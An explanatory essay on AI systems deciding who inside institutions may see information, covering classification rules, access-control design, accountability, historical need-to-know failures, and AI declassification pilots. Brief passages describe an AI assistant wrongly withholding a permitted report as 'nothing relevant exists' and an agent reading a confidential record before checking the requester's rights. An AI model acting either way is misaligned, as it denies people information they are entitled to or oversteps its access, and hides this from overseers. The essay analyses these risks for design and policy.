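# AI Systems as Gatekeepers of Information Inside Institutions

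## Need-to-know, access rules and accountability

Institutions decide which of their members may see which information. For most of their history, registrars, security officers, lawyers and the colleagues who own the files have made these decisions. An AI gatekeeper is an AI system that takes over part of this work by labeling information, approving or refusing requests to see it, or choosing what to reveal in an answer.

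Suppose an engineer at a company that makes battery packs asks the company's internal assistant for the safety report on an overheating fault, and the assistant answers that nothing relevant exists. She can't tell from this answer why she didn't get the report. There may be no such report, or the search may have missed it because of its title. The company's lawyers may have restricted it last month, and the assistant correctly applied the restriction. Or the assistant may have withheld it by mistake when the rules allowed her to see it, which is called a false denial. The opposite mistake, showing someone information they aren't allowed to see, is a false permit.

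An AI assistant is in a position to decide who sees a record because of the access companies give it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in business software, describes the usual set-up, in which the agent can open far more records than any one of its users. Whether a user may see a particular record depends on ownership, approvals, consent or the current version of a policy, and those facts are stored in business systems, not in the user's request. An engineer might ask an ordinary question in good faith when the answer is in a report that the assistant can read, and something must then determine whether she is allowed to read it too.

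### Levels, clearances and compartments

Governments have the most explicit rules about who may see what, and the American rules are public, so most of the vocabulary comes from them. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of secrecy according to the harm officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

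Only officials with original classification authority, which they receive in writing, may decide for the first time that information is secret. They must be able to identify or describe the damage they expect disclosure to cause. Other people only carry existing markings forward, which requires no special authority. For example, someone who summarises a Secret document marks the summary Secret too. The order's term for this is derivative classification. Where there is significant doubt, officials must choose the lower level or not classify the information at all. Marking information as more secret than the rules require is called over-classification.

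To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. A clearance is the institution's finding that it can trust the person with information up to a given level. Need-to-know is a separate finding that the person requires specific information to do a lawful and authorized job. An admiral with a Top Secret clearance who has no part in a project has no right to its files.

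In the American system, whoever holds a classified file decides whether each person who asks for it has a need to know. An assistant that can read every file is in effect the holder of all of them. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the body in the National Archives that supervises classification, addressed AI in a notice of March 2026. The notice requires agencies to follow all existing access rules when they handle classified information on AI systems, and forbids staff to enter such information into systems that aren't accredited for it (ISOO, 2026). But it treats AI as a place where classified information might be held, and has no provision for a system that itself decides who needs to know.

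Some information is further restricted to a compartment, which is open only to people on a specific access list, however high anyone else's clearance. The order's version is the special access program, which a few top officials may create when a statute requires it, or when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the ordinary criteria are not enough. The order also lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone. A person might need weeks to assemble such a collection, but an assistant that searches a whole archive to answer one question could do it by accident.

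Institutions outside government have different reasons for restricting information, but their rules have much the same structure. Hospitals restrict records to protect patients' privacy. Legal departments limit who sees communications between lawyer and client because sharing them can forfeit privilege, the right to keep them out of court. Manufacturers limit who sees a formula partly because the law protects trade secrets only if their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. The engineer's report could be restricted for any of these reasons. It may name injured customers, counsel may have commissioned it for a lawsuit, or it may describe a cell design that competitors would want.

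These are good reasons, but officials can also use them as pretexts. The order therefore forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. It also requires agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions. Wrongly denying these people access breaks the rules, as a leak does, so a system that routinely denies such access fails the order's standard even if it never leaks.

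Access rules can require more than clearance and need-to-know. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires a CIA coordinator to make nine findings before staff of another agency may see the CIA's classified historical records. Some are facts that a database could confirm, such as whether the requester is a current government employee or contractor and whether an official record shows their clearance. Others are judgments, such as whether the request has a clearly delineated scope and whether staff can find and compile the material with reasonable effort. Computers have checked such facts for decades, but people mostly made the judgments until language models arrived.

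### How a computer applies a rule

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a manual from the US standards agency NIST, describes the parts of an access control system. A subject (a person or a program) asks to perform an operation, such as reading or deleting, on an object, such as a file. A policy sets out who may do what, and under which conditions. An access control mechanism receives the request, decides whether the policy allows it, and enforces the decision.

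The simplest policy attaches a list of names to each object. This works, but somebody has to remember to remove names, and people who change jobs accumulate privileges. Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles instead, so that a manager can open one set of files and an analyst another. This is much easier to run, but it works poorly when a decision depends on several facts at once. If viewing medical records requires recent privacy training and a particular location as well as the right job, administrators end up creating a new role for every combination, a problem practitioners call "role explosion".

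Attribute-based access control checks the facts directly, when the request arrives. It compares characteristics of the subject, characteristics of the object, and circumstances such as the time or the threat level against the policy. (Lists and roles are special cases that look at a single attribute, the name or the role.) Here is a small rule, adapted from the hospital examples that Hu and colleagues give:

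> Permit *view* if the subject is a nurse practitioner who works in cardiology and finished privacy training within the past year, and the object is a heart patient's medical record. Otherwise deny.

Nancy Smith, a nurse practitioner in cardiology, finishes her training in March. In June she asks for a heart patient's record, and the system grants access. She asks again the following April without having done any new training, and the system refuses, even though the rule and her job haven't changed. The system always refuses an orthopaedic surgeon, however senior.

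If someone files a heart patient's record under "billing", Nancy will be refused access to it even after she renews her training. The mechanism applies the rule correctly but produces a false denial because the label is wrong. People can label the objects they create, and Hu and colleagues note that automated scanning tools can also assign labels. A system that only labels documents can therefore determine who sees them, even if it never handles access requests.

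Engineers often divide the access-control mechanism into two components. A policy decision point determines whether to permit or deny a request, and a policy enforcement point opens the file or keeps it shut. Oversight depends heavily on this division. The first component sends the second a discrete decision, which the institution can log and an auditor can later compare with the rule and the attributes. The enforcement point also exercises no judgment, so a clever requester cannot persuade it to open the file.

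AI gatekeepers can blur or remove this division. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) proposes building the permission check into the model's reasoning, so that the same process composes the response and judges whether the information is accessible. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) goes beyond allowing or denying access and has the system fit the whole response to the context. This allows selective answers, which leave out or blur information because of who is asking.

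An agent can reach the correct decision and still violate access rules along the way. In an example from *DEPUTYBENCH*, an agent fetches a payment policy and a confidential record about the recipient at the same time, before establishing that the requester has any right to the record. If the agent then refuses the request, anyone who checks only final answers will miss that it had already read the record.

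### What accountability requires

People apply the word "accountability" to so many things they approve of that Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrower definition, in which accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

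Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens disagrees, arguing that the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates accountability from merely providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get things put right. He also argues that transparency alone is not enough. A company could publish every access log on its intranet without any particular person having a duty to read them.

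Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI and concludes that too often nobody can question, debate with or sanction today's systems. In his account, the forum questions a responsible party behind the system, which seems right, since a fine has no effect on a model. He also adds a final step, updating the system, because the process is meant to improve future conduct.

Bovens had public officials and agencies in mind, and people usually know when those have acted. An access decision can leave no trace that the person affected would notice. Fitted to decisions of that sort, his definition yields four conditions:

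1. Someone knows that a decision took place.
2. Someone may ask about it.
3. Reasons are available.
4. Someone can change the decision.

Any right the engineer may have to ask does her no good, because she was told "Nothing relevant exists" and so has no refusal to dispute. Under the executive order, when the mere existence of a record is classified, an agency that receives a public request for it may refuse to confirm or deny that the record exists. That response is frustrating, but the requester knows it is a refusal and that there is something to dispute.

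The person who knows about a restriction need not be the requester. Sometimes telling her that it exists would give away the secret. In that case an overseer has to know, meaning a person or body with a duty to check the institution, such as a board, an inspector general, a court or a legislature. The order provides for this even in special access programs. It gives the director of the Information Security Oversight Office access to them, though an agency head may limit that access to the director and one staff member, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs.

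A right to ask also requires somebody with a duty to answer, so being able to ask a chatbot why it found nothing is not enough.

The Code of Federal Regulations sets a workable standard for how human officials justify classification decisions. An official who classifies information need not write down the expected damage at the time, but must be able to support the decision in writing if someone later challenges it. This relies on the official having had a reason and remembering it. A language model can produce a fluent justification on request, so one written after a challenge is weak evidence of what led to the decision. An AI gatekeeper probably needs a stricter standard than a human official, with the rule, the attributes and the outcome recorded when the decision is made.

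Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend decisions as one possible consequence, but it is a weak one on its own. The engineer might get the report she asked for on appeal while the same faulty label stays on forty other reports, and whoever is responsible for the labels never hears about it. The four conditions are therefore a minimum, and an institution could meet them all without anyone facing a penalty for a bad decision. An accountability gap exists when a decision affects people and nobody has to explain it, correct it and bear the consequences.

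### Three degrees of AI involvement

How hard it is to avoid such a gap depends on how much of the decision the AI system makes. In the mildest arrangement, the software recommends a label or a ruling and a person signs it, which gives a forum someone to question, at least formally. But if that person has to clear two hundred recommendations in a morning and accepts them all, the software is in effect making the decisions, and the only explanation will be that the computer suggested them.

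In other arrangements, people write the policy, and the system finds the facts, applies the policy and responds, with no person in between. *LLMAC* (2026) proposes using a language model this way to rule on access requests and explain its rulings. The engineer's assistant also works this way. Human-written rules constrain such a system less than one might hope, because the system has to interpret them. Under the rule "Engineers may see safety reports relevant to their work", for example, the system holds most of the power because it decides which reports are relevant.

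A system that gathers its own facts can also mistake evidence for permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that contextual information can inform an access decision without itself granting authority. If a manager mentions in an email that the engineer has joined the battery project, the system has a reason to check the project's access list, but the email does not add her to it.

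An AI system may also shape the rules themselves, by drafting policies, deriving them from existing documents, or setting the categories they use. Appeals against single decisions do little to fix a faulty rule that no person wrote, because each denial may follow the rule exactly, and an engineer who appeals will then rightly lose.

Institutions already use or are piloting all three arrangements. The most ambitious pilot is at the Pentagon. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that an AI-backed system could become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions.

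## How need-to-know has failed under human control

AI gatekeepers are starting to take over decisions about who sees information, which people have sometimes made very badly. In four well-documented American cases, information failed to reach someone who needed it or had a duty to examine it. These cases concern the CIA's knowledge of two September 11 hijackers, a secret surveillance program, the Senate's study of CIA detention, and a fatal defect in General Motors cars. In two others, Chelsea Manning and Jack Teixeira had far too much access and leaked secrets. Investigators examined all six cases because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases show how need-to-know fails but not how often.

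The first four failures had different causes, so more information sharing is not a remedy for all of them. At General Motors, and for the most part before September 11, hardly anyone was trying to keep the pieces of information apart, but no one put them together. The White House deliberately kept its surveillance program from government lawyers whose job was to check it, and the Senate's investigators had to work on a computer network that the CIA ran. Better search might have helped the engineers at General Motors, but it would not have helped the lawyers, because the White House had decided that they shouldn't know about the program.

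### Information that never met

In early January 2000 the CIA learned that two suspected al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, had traveled to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur. That month it also learned that Mihdhar had a US visa, and in March it learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA controlled this information, but the FBI needed it to look for the men inside the United States, and the State Department needed it for the watchlist that could have alerted border officials.

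The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) counted 50 to 60 people, some of them on loan from the FBI, who had read at least one of six cables about the men's travel by the end of March 2000, so no single official was holding the information back. One FBI officer drafted a message on January 5 to tell the bureau, but it was never sent, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. According to CBS News, the Justice Department's inspector general gave a different explanation, that the drafter needed permission from the deputy chief of the CIA's Bin Laden unit and never got it. Everyone involved said they remembered nothing about the message. Also on January 5, another officer cabled colleagues that the information had reached the FBI, so anyone who read that cable had reason to think the bureau no longer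 needed to be told. The CIA's inspector general could neither confirm that the FBI had received the information nor rule it out, and found no sign that anyone had checked.

*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, describes a meeting in New York on June 11, 2001, at which the two agencies came close to combining what they knew. An FBI analyst, whom the commission calls "Jane", showed surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur to agents investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, a Navy destroyer. The agents asked why anyone had followed the people in them. Jane had found NSA reports that would have interested the agents greatly, but the reports carried a notice against sharing them with criminal investigators without permission. A CIA analyst, "Dave", was also there and knew about the visa and the flight to Los Angeles. Nobody asked him what he knew,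 and he volunteered nothing. Jane had assumed he would speak up if he knew anything, but he later said that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information.

The agents could not tell Dave's silence from ignorance, so, like the engineer whose assistant finds nothing relevant, they had no refusal to dispute. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on July 4.

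In August an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA reread the old cables in her free time, at a colleague's request, and recognized what they meant. Both men went onto the watchlist on August 24, and the FBI began looking for Mihdhar. One of the Cole agents wanted to join the search. Jane told him he couldn't because of "the wall", the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigation, and she thought he had to destroy his copy of the request. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die".

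Jane had issued the denial in good faith, citing the manual, but she was wrong about the rules. The NSA had already approved passing its information to the criminal agents, and the search for Mihdhar fell within the existing Cole case. The FBI gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and marked it "routine", which gave him 30 days to start.

Nobody knows how much harm this did. The commission thought that a bigger and better search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, though the searchers would have needed luck. It also thought that detaining the men could by itself have derailed the plot. The CIA's inspector general found no "single point of failure".

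After the September 11 attacks, the CIA couldn't reconstruct who had known what. Its director and its counterterrorism chief told Congress that the FBI had known from the beginning about a January 2001 identification linking the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar to a planner of the USS Cole bombing. The 9/11 Commission, which had records that the testimony's drafters lacked, concluded that the FBI's main Cole investigators had learned of the link only after the attacks.

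Employees at General Motors didn't need a clearance to learn why some of the company's cars were killing people, but each department kept its own files and no one was assigned to compare them. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small models could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the air bags. An outside crash investigator worked out the connection between the switch and the air bags. GM had an electronic copy of his report in 2007, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014. Also in 2007, an engineer who worked with GM's liability lawyers began tracking air-bag problems in Cobalts and noticed a pattern.

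GM did have a committee meant to notice when a fault in one part affected another. It included engineers from many vehicle systems, according to Valukas (2014) in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, the results of an investigation that GM commissioned. In November 2004 GM's engineers took possible fixes for the switch to two committees, but no fix resulted. *The Vindicator*, in *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*, also relates his finding that employees were skittish about putting safety concerns on paper, and a search tool cannot find concerns that were never written down.

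Outsiders with a reason to look did better than GM's own investigators. An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer compared the old switches with newer ones, which the investigators had never done, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. GM took 11 years to act on the defect, which affected about 2.6 million cars. By June 2014 the death count was at least 13 (Insurance Journal, 2014). Valukas could not determine who, if anyone, had made the decisions.

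### Information withheld to avoid a check

Weeks after September 11, President Bush authorized a program, code-named Stellar Wind, that let the NSA intercept certain international communications without a court order. It also included other activities that the government kept secret for much longer. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, describes how the White House controlled access to the program. According to Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, the President himself decided every request to admit someone who wasn't involved in running it, including Justice Department officials.

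For Stellar Wind's first year and a half, only three people at the Justice Department outside the FBI had access to it: Attorney General John Ashcroft, an intelligence lawyer, and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. That office normally puts its opinions through rigorous peer review, but Yoo wrote the Stellar Wind opinions by himself. His superior, Jay Bybee, the Senate-confirmed official who answered for the office's work, learned about them from the press after he had left. Bybee couldn't question opinions he didn't know existed, so the most basic of the four conditions of accountability failed inside the office.

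The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order for this sort of surveillance. Yoo argued that the act could not restrict the President's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. But he didn't mention a section of the act that lets the government wiretap without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and chosen to set a limit. He also left out the leading Supreme Court case on conflicts between the President and Congress, and he described some of the program's activities inaccurately. His successors saw these problems soon after they gained access.

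The program's approvals looked much stronger than they were, because several offices had vouched for it but only one man had done the legal analysis. Ashcroft certified the program's legality on the day he first gained access to it. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the Justice Department had reviewed it. The NSA's own lawyers also supported the program, but according to a leaked draft report cited by the digital-rights group EFF, after two years neither the agency's general counsel nor its inspector general had seen the full text of the original legal opinion. Each renewal, about every 45 days, relied on a threat assessment, and the CIA analysts who wrote the early assessments did not know what they were for. Ashcroft wrote in 2004 that he had misunderstood some of the activities he certified.

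The inspectors general did not go so far as to say that the White House shut the lawyers out to avoid their objections, and Yoo, Ashcroft and David Addington, the vice president's counsel, gave them no interviews. The White House had a real secret to protect, and it allowed some scrutiny, since members of Congress received 17 briefings before the program became public. But a wish to limit how many people knew doesn't explain who was told. Hayden described the program to 80 or 90 NSA employees, while the White House refused to give Ashcroft's deputy and chief of staff access to it. The employees needed to know about the program to run it, but the lawyers also needed to know about it to review it. Gonzales also told investigators that the attorney general's approval would have political value if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the program, which suggests he did not want the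 approval for the legal advice behind it.

The secrecy did harm in several ways. For more than two years, the NSA carried out some activities that the Justice Department later found it could not support in law. Prosecutors must hand over certain evidence to defendants, but nobody who prosecuted terrorism cases had access to Stellar Wind until mid-2004, so the department lacked advice from the people best able to judge whether the program had collected any such evidence. At first, a disproportionate share of the CIA employees with access were senior managers, and so few working analysts had access that the CIA could not make full use of the material, which is nearly the opposite of need-to-know. A longer version of the inspectors' report, declassified in 2015, also found that secrecy had hampered the program's effectiveness, according to Roll Call's *Declassified Report Questions Value of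 Warrantless Wiretaps* (2015).

### Overseers who depended on those they oversaw

In 2009 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was preparing to study how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA set up a computer network for the study at one of its own facilities, where CIA employees reviewed the agency's documents and released the relevant ones to a drive for the Senate's staff. The agency under investigation therefore chose which documents the investigators saw and ran the computers on which they wrote about them.

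Little protected the investigators' side of the network. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) states that the CIA and the Senate committee never signed a memorandum on access. Letters between the CIA's director and the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, established an understanding that only CIA technicians would enter the Senate drives, and only to administer the network. But a notice at every login told Senate staff to expect no privacy. According to the blog emptywheel's 2015 account of the inspector general's findings, the network's search tool did not enforce access rights from 2009 until April 2013. Senate staff reported the fault after they noticed that the tool was indexing their own work.

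In January 2014, CIA employees began to suspect that the Senate's staff had copies of internal summaries that the agency regarded as privileged. Two CIA lawyers had three technicians search the Senate drive for the summaries. The lawyers told another CIA team that the director, John Brennan, had ordered its part of the work, but the inspector general found no evidence that he knew of it. After Brennan found out and ordered a halt, the agency's Office of Security still ran a keyword search of the Senate staff's emails and read some of them.

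In February the CIA reported the Senate staff who were investigating it to the Justice Department for possible crimes, which put them at risk of prosecution. The inspector general concluded that the accusation had no factual basis, and the department declined to open a criminal case. *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying* (PBS, 2014) recalls that Brennan had insisted for months that the CIA had little to be ashamed of. He changed his position only after a complaint from Feinstein and a report by his own inspector general. How the Senate's staff had obtained the summaries remained unsettled, because the inspector general looked only at the CIA's conduct.

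The public also learned about the case in stages. The CIA inspector general's one-page *Summary of Report* (2014) says that the Office of Security did not know about Brennan's order to stop. The full report, which became public later, adds that the office had asked the director's staff for approval and gone ahead without waiting for an answer.

An overseer can depend on an institution without using its computers. Valukas chaired a law firm that already served as GM's outside counsel, and he reported that top executives had known few details about the switch. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, complained that he had omitted documents in which senior management treated stalling as a safety defect, and that his report amounted to a defense against criminal charges. His finding about the executives deserves more caution than his findings about the engineers, because GM had the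 most reason to welcome it, though this doesn't prove that he went easy on the executives.

### From "need to know" to "need to share" and back

The 9/11 Commission blamed need-to-know itself for much of what went wrong before the attacks. The rule depends on someone knowing in advance who will need a piece of information. Mihdhar's case shows how unrealistic this can be, since an FBI agent who has never heard of a cable can't explain why he needs it. The commission also objected that officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. It wanted agencies to replace their "need to know" culture with a "need to share" culture.

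Wider sharing also let a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, Chelsea Manning, give WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables in 2010. Her clearance and her account on a shared network gave her access to cables from embassies all over the world that had nothing to do with her work. The government then moved back toward restriction. The State Department disconnected its database of cables from the military's network, and in 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programs to detect insider threats.

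Need-to-know rules did not stop Jack Teixeira, who maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts and shared classified information in online chat rooms until his arrest in April 2023. The leak strained American relations with South Korea and Israel, according to *Task & Purpose*. Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force's inspector general found people in the wing had confused access to a classified system with a need to know. A technician needs access to a system to maintain it, but does not need to read the intelligence stored there. The CIA's technicians had the same kind of access to the Senate's drive and used it to search the investigators' files. An AI assistant with permission to open every file in a company also has this kind of access.

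Some of Teixeira's colleagues knew of as many as four questionable incidents between them, but nobody took the matter above the squadron, according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*. *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) notes that the inspector general counted this intentional failure to report among the main causes of the leak. MeriTalk reported that the inspector general found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew about the leaking itself, and that he listed inconsistent definitions of need-to-know among the indirect causes.

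The Air Force disciplined 15 people over the affair, from a staff sergeant to a colonel, and a federal judge later sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison. After September 11, the CIA's inspector general recommended that a board of outsiders review the performance of individual officials, but two successive directors rejected the idea (The Washington Times, 2007). The cases aren't fully comparable, because the inspector general had found unsatisfactory work at the CIA but no misconduct or lawbreaking. Still, an official who looked at both outcomes could sensibly conclude that a false permit is more likely to end a career than a false denial.

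The commission wanted agencies to write reports so that the substance could circulate widely without revealing its source. Anyone who needed more could ask for it, the network's rules would determine whether they got it, and every query would leave a record. The commission wanted these controls on the data itself as well as on who could log in. Some people cite Manning and Teixeira as evidence that the commission was wrong, but they overlook these limits. In Teixeira's wing, people treated the ability to log in as permission to read, which was close to the reverse of what the commission recommended.

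### Objections, resignations and leaks

In most of these cases somebody saw the problem early, and a few people tried to do something about it. The Cole agent who wanted to search for Mihdhar was right about the rules and said so. He asked for a legal opinion, but he had to go through Jane, who had already refused him, and the answer she passed back supported her. He had no other way to contest the decision and nothing to bargain with.

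The lawyers who objected to Stellar Wind had more to bargain with. When Yoo left in 2003, Patrick Philbin took over his role in the program. Philbin persuaded Addington to admit Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and Goldsmith later got James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, admitted too. By early March 2004 the three had concluded that some of the program's activities had no legal basis. Ashcroft agreed, but he fell seriously ill the same day, and Comey became acting attorney general.

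On March 10 Gonzales and the President's chief of staff took a renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room for him to sign. According to Comey, Ashcroft repeated the legal objections and pointed out that Comey was now the attorney general. The President renewed the program the next morning anyway, with Gonzales certifying it instead of Ashcroft. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters. On March 12 Comey told the President the department's objections, which Comey thought he had not fully heard before. Mueller told the President that he was considering resigning.

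On the evening of March 16, Gonzales was still telling Comey in writing that the President had settled the legal question. The next day the President agreed to change or stop the activities that the Justice Department considered unlawful. The inspectors general don't say that the threats to resign changed his mind, but legal argument alone had failed for more than a week. The threats mattered because the White House wanted the FBI's help and had long valued the attorney general's signature. An AI gatekeeper has no post to resign from, so giving it these officials' work may remove this safeguard.

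The same officials had also helped keep the program going. Philbin began raising his concerns with Ashcroft in August 2003, but he and Goldsmith advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the program while they worked on a new analysis, so the activities they doubted continued for months. Ashcroft had signed renewals for more than two years without understanding everything he was approving. On March 12, Comey decided not to order the FBI to stop cooperating, after Goldsmith advised him that the President's view of the law bound the whole executive branch.

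A person given an improper order can refuse it, but many people don't. The three CIA technicians searched the Senate's drive without objecting when the lawyers told them to, and then lacked candor when the inspector general interviewed them.

The revolt at the Justice Department also stayed secret. Most people did not learn of the program until December 2005, when *The New York Times* published a series of articles about it. The President then acknowledged part of it, and in 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general to investigate. By early 2007 court orders had replaced his authorizations. The articles were probably not the only cause, since the White House said the change had taken two years of work.

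Leaks can expose wrongdoing because they bypass whoever controls access, which also means nobody inside the institution can limit what they reveal to evidence of it. Manning leaked video of an American helicopter crew killing civilians in Baghdad, including two Reuters employees. Manning also leaked many cables that revealed no abuse, some of which named people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence.

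## How AI labels documents as secret or releasable

Access rules work only as well as the labels they rely on. American agencies have begun using AI systems to help decide which documents are secret and which the public can read, mainly because people make these decisions slowly and often badly.

### What human classifiers get wrong

Federal classifiers once blacked out the numbers of Minuteman, Titan II and submarine-launched missiles the United States had during the Cold War, although many public reports had already printed them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Classification Wars*. In 1997, the author L. Douglas Keeney obtained from the National Archives a 1958 plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which was later published as a book. He told Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, that when he went back in 2005, the boxes had been stripped. The government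 had reclassified the plan while the book was still for sale on Amazon.

Nobody knows how common such mistakes are. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* blames a lack of objective standards, and notes that the CIA often overrules the State Department when State wants to release a document. The last government-wide count is from 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones. The Information Security Oversight Office then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data was so poor. If the figures are roughly right, there were more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one, so a mistake in an original decision can be repeated in many derivative ones.

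Human reviewers also can't keep up with the volume of records. The State Department's reviewers can handle at most eight million pages a year, according to Perspectives on History (2023). They review over 100,000 diplomatic cables annually and will have to review more than 650,000 by 2030. The Clinton presidential library has about 4 terabytes of digital records, and the Obama library has 250. The Public Interest Declassification Board, a federal advisory body, once estimated that the National Archives had a backlog of about 400 million pages more than 25 years old.

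A backlog in reviewing records can expose secrets as well as delay releases. Executive Order 13526 automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value after 25 years unless a review exempts them, so a record that should stay secret can lose its protection because nobody reviewed it in time.

### From guidance to label

Suppose the classification guide for an air-defense radar lists the radar's existence as Unclassified and its range as Secret. A labeling system first turns each page into text, which for old paper means scanning it and correcting for misread letters. It then looks for passages that fall under an entry in the guide, such as a sentence giving the distance at which the radar picked up an aircraft. If it finds such a sentence, it marks the page Secret and scores the strength of the match. A person reviews pages with middling scores.

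ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that works for the Pentagon, has designed a longer version of this process for old documents (ARLIS, 2024). Its software first checks for existing markings, then for material that belongs to other agencies, which must rule on it themselves. Next it looks for nuclear or intelligence information that nobody marked. The remaining steps apply the Pentagon's list of exemptions, the kinds of information that may stay secret past the deadline.

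ARLIS matches each exemption to its own small model or search. In a demonstration on unclassified documents about the Vietnam War, the software checked for mentions of Agent Orange or napalm under one exemption and references to neutral countries under another. A reviewer who hovers over a highlighted phrase can see why the software flagged it. ARLIS prefers this design to a single large model because engineers can repair one faulty rule without replacing the whole system. ARLIS would let software apply some exemptions without a reviewer, such as those that depend on a single keyword, but expects that others will always need a person.

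Data scientists at the State Department instead trained software on old cables and the decisions reviewers had made about them, and it learned which features went with which decision. It now gives each new cable a score between 0 and 1, where scores near 0 mean release and scores near 1 mean keep secret. A diagram from the State Department (2024) shows three cables with scores of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.89. ARLIS gives the cut-offs as 0.9 and 0.1, so the software would keep the first cable secret, release the second, and send the third to a person because its score is 0.01 below the upper cut-off.

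A score of 0.04 can be read as a 4% chance that a cable contains a secret only if reviewers have read a large batch of cables with that score and found secrets in about four of every hundred. The cut-offs matter as much as the scores. An office short of reviewers could raise the lower cut-off from 0.1 to 0.3, and the software would then release cables that a person used to read, without any change to the guidance.

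### The State Department's cables and the Kennedy files

Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) used machine learning to examine nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. They found that cables about military operations or international negotiations were more likely to be classified, as were high-level communications. The department's own pilot began in October 2022 and cost $400,000, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department*.

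The team trained the pilot's software on cables from 1995 and 1996 and tested it on cables from 1997 that people had already reviewed. Jeffery Charlston, who headed the review program, reported in Perspectives on History that 99.29% of the software's "release" classifications were correct, as were 81.43% of its "keep secret" classifications. In March 2023 his reviewers read a sample of cables from 1998, and the data scientists retrained the software on the reviewers' decisions. The software then processed all 121,536 cables from 1998 in 20 minutes, a job that would have taken the team a year. It cleared 72,891 for release, kept 1,427 secret and could not classify 47,218.

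"Correct" here means that the software agreed with a human reviewer, so a model that copied all of the reviewers' mistakes would get a perfect score. Some accounts of the project blur the difference between agreement and accuracy. FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* reports that the model matched reviewers 97% to 99% of the time. The National Security Archive's *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023) restates this as a claim that the model is as accurate as human professionals.

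The 99.29% is high mainly because most cables are harmless. If the 1997 rates held for 1998, the software cleared about 520 cables that reviewers would have withheld and rightly withheld about 1,160, so it was wrong about nearly a third of the sensitive cables it decided on. The real record may well be better, since retraining could have improved the software and reviewers might have over-classified some of the 520. Most of the sensitive cables were presumably among those the software left undecided, which people read.

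Human reviewers check every cable the AI decides to withhold and every cable it scores close to the cut-off. Cables that the AI confidently marks for release get something more like the quality control that reviewers do on each other's work. Reviewers are therefore likely to catch a cable that was wrongly withheld but more likely to miss one that was wrongly released, even though a release can't be undone.

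Still, the project has reviewed more cables than people could have in the same time. By June 2024 the software had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume left for people by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department also reported more consistent decisions. It deliberately keeps people in the process to read the cables the model is unsure of and to notice when the topics change.

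In June 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, described a more hurried use of AI, which helped her office decide which files on the assassination of President Kennedy to declassify. Associated Press' *Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work* (2025) reports that her office released tens of thousands of pages. In remarks that appear in The Hill's *Gabbard*, she said that people used to look at every page. Baio's *Tulsi Gabbard says she used AI to decide which JFK assassination files* notes that the government accidentally released some of the Kennedy documents with people's Social Security numbers in them. Nothing shows that AI caused this, but a person reading each page would have had a chance to stop it.

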